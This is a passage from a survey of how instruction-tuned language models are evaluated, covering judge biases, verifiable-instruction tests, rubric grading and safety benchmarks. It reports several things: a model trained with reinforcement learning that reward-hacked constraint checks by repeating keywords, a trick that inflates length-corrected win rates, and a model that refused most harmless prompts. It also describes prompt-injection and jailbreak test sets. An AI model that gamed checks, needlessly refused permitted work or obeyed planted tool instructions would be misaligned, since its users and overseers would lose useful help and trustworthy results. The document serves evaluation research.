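| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
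| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points and its corrected score by 10. With standard prompts, Mixtral scored above the June 2023 GPT-4 before the correction and 6.5 points below it afterward. Across 38 models, the correction raised the correlation with the Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.07).

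The correction leaves some length bias, as Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers. The regression also does not separate padding from useful detail, so a model that writes more when it has more to explain may score lower than it should. The correction also created a new way to inflate scores. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only strong ones of about the baseline's length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and raised it to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

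### Formatting, answer order and the judge's own family

Headings, bold text and lists also affect judges. To correct for this, Li and colleagues added these features and length to the Bradley–Terry model behind Arena-Hard. Before the correction, asking Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With it, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7, but the version asked to use more formatting scored 34.9. All three versions used the same weights, so the corrected scores still depended on style, though they varied less than the raw ones.

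The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. AlpacaEval randomises the order, and Arena-Hard runs every comparison in both orders. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) counts a comparison as a tie if the verdict depends on the order. One set of 1,500 comparisons had 213 ties of all kinds, so order changed the outcome at most 14% of the time. Running both orders removes the advantage of coming first or second, but leaves some comparisons without a clear winner.

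A judge may also favour itself or related models. Dubois and colleagues compared four models with GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo as judge gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large also gave the other three models win rates 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only part of the 13-point difference looks like self-preference. Three different judges ranked the five models in the same order. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than voters did and Claude models lower. Combining its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias and raised the correlation with the Arena from 0.93 to 0.97. Adding judges does not help with a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

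### Instructions that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, created IFEval to test models on instructions that can be checked without a judge. Its 541 prompts contain instructions such as writing at least 400 words or avoiding commas. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions it followed. If a model follows two of the three instructions in one prompt and the only instruction in another, its prompt-level accuracy is 50% and its instruction-level accuracy is 75%.

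Each measure has a strict and a loose version. The loose version repeats the check after removing bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, so that an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" does not cause a failure. It can also wrongly pass an answer that broke a word limit. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strictest of the four versions and 85.4% on the most lenient.

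By 2025, models with only two billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, therefore wrote new constraints, as the Tülu 3 team had done for IFEval-OOD. Their test, IFBench, attaches 58 new constraints to 300 unpublished requests from real users. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Researchers were still using both tests in the second half of 2026. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports strict accuracy on each, and *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints that apply to only part of an answer, which IFBench lacks.

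A program can check whether a response contains five keywords, but not whether the response answers the question. Pyatkin and colleagues took Tülu 3 8B after DPO and trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for satisfying constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. In an extreme case, a model given a word problem about a flower shop and a list of words to include repeated the words over and over.

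Adding a reward for general answer quality restored the win rate to 31.6%, but the IFBench score fell back to 30%. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* describes a newer training method called CALIF. Models trained with it won 78% of comparisons on IFBench prompts against models trained with the original method, counting ties as half a win.

### Grading against a rubric

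A rubric divides a request into criteria that a grader can check one at a time, including ones that no simple program could test. HealthBench uses rubrics to grade medical advice. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as a test with 5,000 conversations and physician-written rubrics, in which 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. The scores cover seven themes and five aspects of an answer. Worst-case performance was about a third lower than average performance, which is a serious weakness in medicine and would not show in an average score.

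For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote the prompts and grading criteria for 1,645 conversations. Each conversation tests whether a model can follow at least six instructions in one request, instructions from earlier turns, or instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. The experts kept only prompts on which an existing model had failed. The grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks each criterion as met or not, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. A typical single-turn rubric has seven criteria, so a model that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 70% of the time. GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the conversations in late 2025.

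Rubric scores still depend on the grader. When He and colleagues used rubrics for training, a grader they had fine-tuned on human judgements did better than an ordinary prompted model, but the public benchmark uses a prompted model. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* uses the single-turn part of AdvancedIF and reports both the share of individual criteria met and the share of answers that meet every criterion, so near misses are visible.

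*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) has 1,239 writing tasks, from legal opinions to advertisements. A language model writes five criteria for each task. A smaller model, fine-tuned for the purpose, scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the average is the final score. This method agreed with people's judgments 83% of the time, compared with 65% and 59% for two methods that used fixed criteria. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) describes both WritingBench and a newer test, Arena-Write, which compares a model's answers to 100 users' writing tasks with those of strong baseline models. The RuDE probe also uses rubric datasets, but to evaluate base models before tuning.

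### Reweighting ordinary benchmarks

Another approach is to predict preferences from benchmarks that developers already run. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, propose a method called BenchAlign that gives some questions more weight than others. If *x*ᵢₘ is model *i*'s result on question *m*, its new score is

*s*ᵢ = Σ *w*ₘ *x*ᵢₘ

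For every pair in which model *i* ranks above model *j* in the target preferences, training adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))), where *s* is a model's weighted score. The penalty is large when the scores put the two models in the wrong order.

The researchers used results from about 4,400 models on about 21,000 questions in mathematics, science, reasoning and general knowledge. They learned the weights from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and tested them on larger ones. Without reweighting, the Spearman correlation with a ranking by helpfulness was 0.33, so ordinary benchmark averages poorly predicted which models gave the preferred answers. Reweighting raised the correlation to 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the best single task.

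The target ranking came from a reward model that scored answers to IFEval prompts, with no direct votes from people. If a reward model favours long answers, the new weights may reproduce that bias. Results also depended on the choice of reward model. With another one, the correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.39. The method needed around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Some groups of 20 models worked nearly as well as the full set, but the researchers found no way to identify them in advance.

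### Base model or tuning data?

To someone choosing a base model, a chat score is useful only to the extent that it reflects the base model. Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA models of different sizes on the same datasets, which allows a rough comparison. These are AlpacaEval win rates against one of OpenAI's older models, without length correction:

| Tuning data | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
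| Flan V2, mostly short answers to academic tasks | 3.1 | 3.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture written by people | 28.7 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 43.4 |
| Tülu mixture, with added GPT output | 48.6 | 56.5 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| ShareGPT conversations | 62.4 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |

Tuning data affected win rate more than model size did. The 7B model tuned on ShareGPT had a win rate 19 points higher than the 65B model tuned on human-written data. Some of that gap is probably superficial, but not all of it, because the datasets differ in content as well as style. The 7B Tülu model also had a higher win rate than the 65B model tuned on human-written data, yet human annotators found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. Among the 13B models, the one tuned on Flan V2 scored slightly higher on MMLU than the one tuned on ShareGPT (50.6% against 49.3%), even though its win rate was 67 points lower.

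When the tuning data are the same, large differences between base models show up in win rates. With the Tülu mixture, the win rates were 23.5% for Pythia 6.9B, 25.9% for OPT 6.7B, 48.6% for LLaMA 7B and 57.3% for Llama 2 7B. The two LLaMA models had trained on at least three times as much text as the others. Smaller differences are less reliable. OPT had a higher win rate than Pythia but did worse on all five other benchmarks in the comparison. The 65B Tülu model did better than the 30B one on the same five, but its win rate was half a point lower.

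Program-checked scores also depend heavily on tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Qwen 2.5 7B base model only to satisfy constraints, and it scored 53.7% on IFBench but 1.1% on AlpacaEval. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on a smaller set of better examples instead of the full dataset improved the quality of a model's answers but lowered its IFEval score.

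Tuning sometimes removes the difference in scores between two starting models. On WritingBench, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 6.35 and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 7.43. After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same 12,000 writing examples, both scored 8.49, so the final scores gave no reason to prefer either starting model. The model that graded them had also selected the training examples, so both may have learned to write text that this model scores highly.

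## How safety behaviour is measured after tuning

Developers also test a tuned model's safety by checking whether it helps with harmful requests, declines harmless ones, repeats falsehoods or stereotypes, or has dangerous knowledge. Each behaviour needs its own test, and the meaning of a high score differs from test to test.

### The tests and their scoring

Ettinger and colleagues explain in detail how they ran the safety tests for Olmo 3. Several of the tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. Higher scores are meant to indicate safer behaviour, except for BBQ's separate bias scores.

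| Test | What the model receives | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 harmful requests | output that a classifier labels safe |
| WildGuardTest | 749 adversarial prompts | output that a classifier labels safe |
| Do-Anything-Now, JailbreakTrigger | 300 and 400 prompts with jailbreaks | refusing |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written in the style of jailbreaks | refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones |
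| XSTest | 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them | refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones |
| StrongReject | 2,294 requests for forbidden content, most with jailbreaks | answers that a classifier rates as less harmful |
| ToxiGen | 1,400 prompts, each listing ten toxic sentences about a social group | text that a classifier labels non-toxic |
| BBQ | 4,482 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups | correct answers, with separate scores for bias |
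| WMDP | 734 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | wrong answers |

One classifier, WildGuard, grades the six tests in the first five rows, so any mistake it makes regularly could affect all six. The team used its label for whether the output was safe to score HarmBench and WildGuardTest, and its label for whether the model refused to score the other four. An answer that discusses the dangers of a plan without helping anyone carry it out could count as safe without counting as a refusal.

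Measuring whether a model's answers contain harmful content can lead to different conclusions from measuring whether they comply with harmful requests. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small chat models on a general instruction dataset. They then graded the models' answers to harmful requests with one classifier that detects harmful content and another that detects compliance. The two classifiers gave different results for how fine-tuning had affected safety.

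StrongReject has its own classifier, which rates answers on a five-point scale. The score uses the probability the classifier assigns to each rating, not just the most likely one. If it assigns 70% to the safest rating and 30% to the most harmful, the answer scores 70 out of 100.

TruthfulQA has about 800 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. For *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, their report on the first OLMo, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) had models write answers to these questions. Two fine-tuned Llama 2 models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and the score was the share of answers that were both. If only truth counted, a model could get a perfect score by declining to answer every question. Other researchers use a multiple-choice version.

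BBQ is meant to detect stereotyping. One of its ambiguous questions describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Ettinger and colleagues therefore also report bias scores, which measure how far a model's answers lean toward stereotypes, with zero meaning no lean. Among the 7B and 8B Instruct models they compared, Granite 3.3 8B had the lowest accuracy (68.8%) but also the lowest bias score on ambiguous questions (4.5).

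WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The Olmo 3 team reports the error rate, so a model that guesses at random among the four options scores about 75. Qwen 3 32B scored 24.0, so it answered 76% of the questions correctly. The test can show whether an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge has worked, but using it to choose a base model favours models that know less.

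### Refusal and over-refusal

A model can score well on harmful requests by refusing almost everything, so XSTest and WildJailbreakTest also include harmless prompts. Averaging the results for the two kinds of prompt hides whether a model tends to comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
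| Hazel | 99% | 61% | 80% |
| Rowan | 70% | 90% | 80% |

Suppose Hazel and Rowan each receive 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones like those in the test. Hazel helps with one harmful request and refuses 351 harmless ones. Rowan helps with 30 harmful requests and refuses 90 harmless ones. Hazel therefore gives 29 fewer harmful answers but 261 more needless refusals, which is nine extra refusals for each harmful answer avoided. Hazel is the better choice only if a harmful answer is more than nine times as bad as a needless refusal.

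Ettinger and colleagues, for example, compared K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, with Olmo 3 Think 32B. K2-V2 averaged 88.5 on the six development tests, the highest in the comparison. On WildJailbreakTest, it refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. This problem was barely visible on XSTest, where K2-V2 scored 87.9%. To reach that score, it must have answered at least 78% of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. Whether it refuses a harmless request seems to depend heavily on the wording.

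The average gives harmless prompts little weight. A program that refused every request would score 100 on four of the six tests, 50 on WildJailbreakTest and 44 on XSTest, for an average of 82.4. By comparison, Qwen 3 32B averages 69.0 and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B averages 83.6.

Tuning can move a model a long way between caution and compliance. These WildJailbreakTest results are all for models built on the Olmo 3 32B base model:

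| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Think, after SFT | 17.6 | 99.2 |
| Think 3.0, final | 25.6 | 99.7 |
| Think 3.1, after more reinforcement learning | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 83.5 | 86.9 |
| Instruct 3.1, final | 60.5 | 98.8 |

The refusal rate for harmful prompts ranges from 18% to 84% among models tuned from the same base model. As with chat scores, a large gap between two companies' models may therefore come from tuning alone. Pre-training can also affect later safety, but measuring its effect requires applying the same tuning to each base model.

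Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 tuned models on 56 benchmarks. Models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests. This suggests that models differ mostly in how cautious they are and less in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Scores before and after tuning

A base model's safety score is hard to compare with a tuned model's because the two usually receive different prompts. Groeneveld and colleagues report that OLMo 7B produced toxic text for 81.4% of ToxiGen prompts before tuning, 14.4% after SFT and 1.7% after DPO. The base model received each prompt unchanged and continued it, stopping at the first line break or after 512 tokens. The tuned models received the prompt in a chat template with a request to complete it, and could write several lines.

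A list of toxic sentences is likely to continue with another toxic sentence, so a base model that writes one is continuing the text as it was pre-trained to do. The 81.4% is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond if a user asked it for an insult. A base model that was worse at continuing patterns might score as safer. The drop after SFT reflects changes in both the model and the prompt. The further drop after DPO is easier to interpret because both tuned versions used the chat template.

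Comparing tuned models with each other avoids this problem. Tülu 2 7B, which the Allen Institute built from Llama 2 using nearly the same tuning data, produced toxic text for 7.0% of prompts after SFT and 0.5% after DPO. Its rate was 7.4 points lower than the tuned OLMo's after SFT, but only 1.2 points lower after DPO.

Other safety tests have a related problem, because classifiers can misjudge output that doesn't answer the request. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, one version answered many safety questions with a single character. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The fine-tuned models' measured harmfulness also rose as their output became less coherent.

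Even a perfect classifier would not make the scores comparable. A model that responded to every prompt with the letter B would fail the harmful half of XSTest and pass the harmless half, because it never refuses. It would get a perfect score on ToxiGen because the letter is not toxic. On WMDP, it would appear to have no dangerous knowledge, because the Olmo 3 team's software accepts only answers in the required format. A base model that often fails to answer could therefore look dangerous on one test and safe on another.

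### What a saturated test can still show

By late 2025, ToxiGen could no longer distinguish between most tuned models. Of the 36 ToxiGen results in the Olmo 3 safety tables, which include intermediate stages of training, 34 are between 99.5 and 100. Desai and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the gap between the best model and the median is less than 5% of the possible score range. ToxiGen meets this definition in the Olmo 3 tables, where the best and median scores are both 100.

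A difference of a tenth of a point on this test is one or two prompts out of 1,400, so it gives no reason to prefer one model to another. If a model produces no toxic text on 1,400 randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below about 0.2%, but this limit does not apply to other kinds of harmful request.

A low ToxiGen score is still good evidence that something is wrong. OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B scored 86.4, or about 190 toxic outputs, and its score of only 20.0 on HarmBench showed that the problem was wider. But a high ToxiGen score is weak evidence that a model is safe. OpenThinker3 7B scored 97.4 on ToxiGen and 26.7 on HarmBench, and a 7B version of DeepSeek R1 scored 99.7 and 50.7. Developers can still use ToxiGen to check that a change in tuning has not brought back toxic output.

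### Do safety tests measure capability?

A model may score higher on a safety test simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that this was true of many popular tests. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in ability as progress on safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They arranged the results in a matrix *B*, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Principal component analysis then found the set of benchmark weights *v* that best captured the differences between models. The capability score of model *i* is

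Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the ordinary benchmark scores. The researchers then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety test, reversing test scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions whose answer is in the text | 0.77 |
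| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.62 |
| HarmBench requests with three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA was more closely related to general capability than many capability tests were to each other. It also had a correlation of 0.83 with training compute. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. They recommended reporting each new safety test's correlation with capability and concentrating research on problems that will not be solved just by making models larger.

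A test whose scores correlate highly with general capability may still measure a safety property. A model that knows more may repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that a safety property can improve with capability, but they object to claiming that improvement as safety progress and to directing safety research at it. For someone choosing a base model, running TruthfulQA adds little information if it ranks the candidates much as MMLU does.

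Researchers can also limit the effect of capability by comparing tuning methods on the same base model. Ren and colleagues considered this but doubted that others would stick to it, because people tend to ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. The comparison is still informative when a team does it properly, but it cannot help in choosing between base models, which differ in capability.

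The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, so the high correlations may not hold among models of similar capability. For example, in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often models correctly recognised harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless. The correlation between this rate and MMLU scores was 0.85 for the first nine models but only 0.16 for 20.

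Later studies support the original argument for some tests but not others. Desai and colleagues removed benchmarks with unreliable rankings and compared the remaining 48. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, which agrees with the 2024 result for questions whose answer is in the text. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal and over-refusal were clearly distinct. OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, was much more closely related to other over-refusal tests than to any kind of capability test. The main patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

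Desai and colleagues also found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently, partly because of how the tests were scored. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a format, such as multiple choice or grading by a judge model, than if they were meant to measure the same thing. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal tests with written answers. The researchers do not treat weak agreement as proof that the tests are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that are not necessarily correlated.

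*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how models behave when acting as agents, found almost no relation between capability and safety. The correlation between a model's Arena rating and its safety score on the benchmark was about 0.10. Claude 4 Sonnet had a high Arena rating but was less prone to unsafe behaviour than most models rated above it.

Together, these studies suggest that a stronger base model will usually improve TruthfulQA scores and BBQ accuracy, and lower WMDP scores. They give no good reason to expect a stronger base model to improve refusal.

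### What single-turn tests miss about agents

HarmBench, XSTest and the other tests described for Olmo 3 grade one response to one prompt. An agent may take many steps to finish a task, and can use tools to read files, send messages or run code. A test that stops after one response would not detect an agent carrying out a harmful task bit by bit, or obeying instructions that an attacker has placed in a web page it reads.

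AgentHarm, a benchmark from 2025, gives agents harmful tasks that need several steps. Wang, Han and colleagues ran its 44 basic public tasks, which cover eight categories of harm, on 19 models. Each task has a list of criteria, and a judge model helps to grade how many the agent met. The researchers define the safety score as

1 − average share of criteria met

An agent that meets half the criteria on every task scores 0.5. The benchmark records refusals separately and does not count them directly in this score, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, 0.89, although it was one of the weakest models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It may have been unable to complete some of the tasks. But lack of ability cannot explain all the results, because Mistral Nemo did even worse on GPQA and scored only 0.35 for safety.

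Wang, Han and colleagues also used the InjecAgent benchmark to test whether models resist instructions planted in the information that tools return. Llama 3.1 8B resisted 32% of these attacks, counting only valid outputs. GPT-4.1 nano resisted 94%, but it did worse than Llama on AgentHarm, where it scored 0.42.

Single-turn tests provide some information about how models behave as agents. The researchers gave the models StrongReject prompts with jailbreaks and compared the results with the agent scores, adjusting for performance on MMLU and GPQA. The correlation was 0.72 with AgentHarm, though the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97), and only 0.21 with InjecAgent, which was not statistically significant. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may therefore also refuse similar tasks when it has tools, but its refusals give little indication of whether an attacker could redirect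 it.

Agent tests are even harder to use on base models than single-turn tests. AgentHarm requires a model that can call tools, a skill that developers usually teach in post-training. A base model without that skill would fail most of the tasks and get a high safety score as a result.

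## Experiments that give every base model the same tuning

Published chat models are a poor guide to the base models they came from because developers tune them differently. Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B averaged 70.3 and 70.5 on eight science and commonsense tests before tuning. Yet in the results that Groeneveld and colleagues collected for the first OLMo, Falcon's official chat version had an AlpacaEval win rate of 14.0% and Llama 2's had 87.3%. A fixed-recipe comparison avoids this problem by giving each base model the same tuning data and procedure.

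### Early comparisons at the Allen Institute

In 2023, Wang and colleagues applied SFT to eight base models from four families, using the same Tülu data mixture. The averages below cover MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, TyDiQA and HumanEval. The team did not run AlpacaEval on the untuned models, which could barely follow instructions.

| Base model | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Average before tuning | Average after tuning | AlpacaEval win rate after tuning |
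|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 0.18 | not reported | 21.4 | 25.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 | not reported | 26.7 | 23.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 | 26.7 | 36.2 | 48.6 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.0 | 33.6 | 42.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 | 34.2 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.0 | 43.0 | 50.7 | 64.0 |
| LLaMA 30B | 1.4 | 47.6 | 52.5 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 | 54.1 | 55.7 | 61.8 |

Wang and colleagues called the base model "paramount". After tuning, Pythia only reached the average score that LLaMA 7B had before tuning. The researchers thought the amount of pre-training text was the likely reason, but the two model families also differ in their data and design, so this comparison can't show which difference was the cause.

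The six LLaMA and Llama 2 models ranked the same on the five-test average before and after tuning, so someone choosing by the untuned average would have picked the model that scored highest on it after tuning. Single tests were less reliable. Llama 2 7B led LLaMA 7B by 2 points on GSM8K before tuning and by 12 points afterward, while its lead on MMLU fell from 10 points to 4. The top of the order also differed on AlpacaEval, where Llama 2 13B came first, although its lead of about 2 points over the two larger models could be due to chance.

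The team reported safety scores before and after tuning only for the two smaller LLaMA models. The share of toxic output on ToxiGen fell from 85.4% to 10.6% for the 7B model and from 82.6% to 0.1% for the 13B model. The share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 26.2% to 44.6% for the 7B model and from 23.6% to 41.6% for the 13B model. After the same tuning, the 13B model produced less toxic output than the 7B model but gave fewer true and informative answers.

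The following year, Groeneveld and colleagues tuned OLMo 7B on the data for Tülu 2, which the institute had built on Llama 2, and compared the result with Tülu 2 7B.

| Model | MMLU | AlpacaEval | Toxic output on ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untuned | 28.3 | not tested | 81.4 | 31.6 |
| OLMo after SFT | 47.3 | 57.0 | 14.4 | 41.2 |
| OLMo after SFT and DPO | 46.2 | 69.3 | 1.7 | 52.0 |
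| Llama 2 after SFT | 50.4 | 73.9 | 7.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 after SFT and DPO | 50.7 | 85.1 | 0.5 | not reported |

On the eight tests on which Llama 2 and Falcon were level, untuned OLMo was only 1.2 points behind Llama 2. After the same SFT, OLMo's AlpacaEval win rate was 17 points lower than Llama 2's. The MMLU gap shrank instead. Wang and colleagues had measured untuned Llama 2 at 41.8%, 13.5 points above OLMo, but after SFT the gap was about 3 points.

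Groeneveld and colleagues suggested that the gap remained because Llama 2's pre-training data contained MMLU test questions and because the Tülu mixture "was primarily designed for Llama models". OLMo, they added, might need a different mixture. Leaked MMLU questions could not easily explain Llama 2's 17-point lead on AlpacaEval, so either Llama 2 was a better base for chat or the tuning data suited it better. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because it used only one mixture.

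The two recipes also differed slightly. The OLMo team chose the SFT learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, in small pilot runs on OLMo. They also split long conversations into pieces of 2,048 tokens, the maximum sequence length in OLMo's pre-training, whereas Llama 2 had trained on sequences twice as long.

### Practice with the test task

A base model can score higher on a test than an equally able one because its training text included many questions of the same kind. This can happen without contamination, where the test questions themselves appear in the training text.

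Zhang and colleagues argue that this practice distorts comparisons between models. On Natural Questions Open, a benchmark that asks for short factual answers, the untuned Qwen 1.5 14B ranked about 50th of 61 models, just behind a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After the researchers tuned every model on the benchmark's training questions, Qwen ranked about 14th and the GPT-2 model about 57th. Qwen's low initial score had little to do with how well it could learn the task.

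The train-before-test method fine-tunes each model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. This suits someone who plans to tune the model anyway, because earlier exposure to similar tasks is a poor reason to prefer one base model if tuning can easily provide it. The method cannot remove the advantage a model gains from having memorised the test's answers.

### Train-before-test

Zhang and colleagues chose 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples, covering language understanding, commonsense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, GPT-2, Pythia and Yi families. Some were base models and others were already instruction-tuned.

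For every combination of model and benchmark, the team tuned a fresh copy of the model on up to 50,000 training examples for five epochs, or passes through the data. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. They tried learning rates of 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁵, and kept the checkpoint that did best on separate validation questions. They selected 1,464 tuned models this way, from at least three times as many training runs, and tested each one without solved examples in the prompt.

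They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 under direct evaluation to 0.76 after tuning. If there were no ties, two benchmarks would on average put 76% of model pairs in the same order before tuning and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

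Several checks suggest that the improvement is real. Giving the untuned models five solved examples raised average agreement only to 0.61. With statistically insignificant differences treated as ties, agreement was 0.58 before tuning and 0.77 after. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, where scores are more precise, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.80.

A single principal component of the scores explained 70% of their variance before tuning and 86% after it. For the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. The researchers interpret a model's score on this component as its general potential, and that score rises with pre-training compute.

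Much of this consistency comes from comparing very small models with much larger ones. The agreement is weaker among models of similar size:

| Parameters (billions) | Kendall's tau, direct evaluation | Kendall's tau, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
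| all 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

A tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks rank only about 64% of model pairs in the same order. Someone choosing between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could not safely assume that the best model after tuning on one task would also be the best after tuning on another. Rankings of the Yi models, which all used similar amounts of pre-training compute, also agreed poorly across benchmarks, with a tau of 0.30 even after tuning. Some groups contained only a handful of models, so these figures are rough.

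The choice of benchmarks may also have affected the results. The team excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with tuning, and rankings on those might have agreed less. They left out a sixth benchmark because its direct ranking disagreed with almost all the others. That exclusion probably made direct evaluation look better, and so the benefit of tuning look smaller.

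For someone building an assistant, the main limitation is that the experiment did not test open-ended chat or refusal. In 22 of the 24 benchmarks, the model only had to give the correct option a higher probability than the others. The tuning was also narrower than an assistant's. High agreement among the 24 rankings therefore does not show that any of them would match a ranking by chat quality or safety. The researchers also tested no model above 14 billion parameters.

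### Using the test questions for practice

Many newer benchmarks have no training set. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) instead train models with reinforcement learning on the test questions, without using the answers.

The first stage of the method trains the model on a single question with a known answer, mainly to teach it the format. The second stage samples 32 answers to each test question and rewards those that match the most common one. The most common answer is often wrong if the model has not learned the format. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a test of medical diagnosis, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

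With both stages, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The researchers also trained several models on half of MATH500, a mathematics test, to check whether the models were merely fitting the test questions. The models scored nearly the same on the other half as on the half they were trained on.

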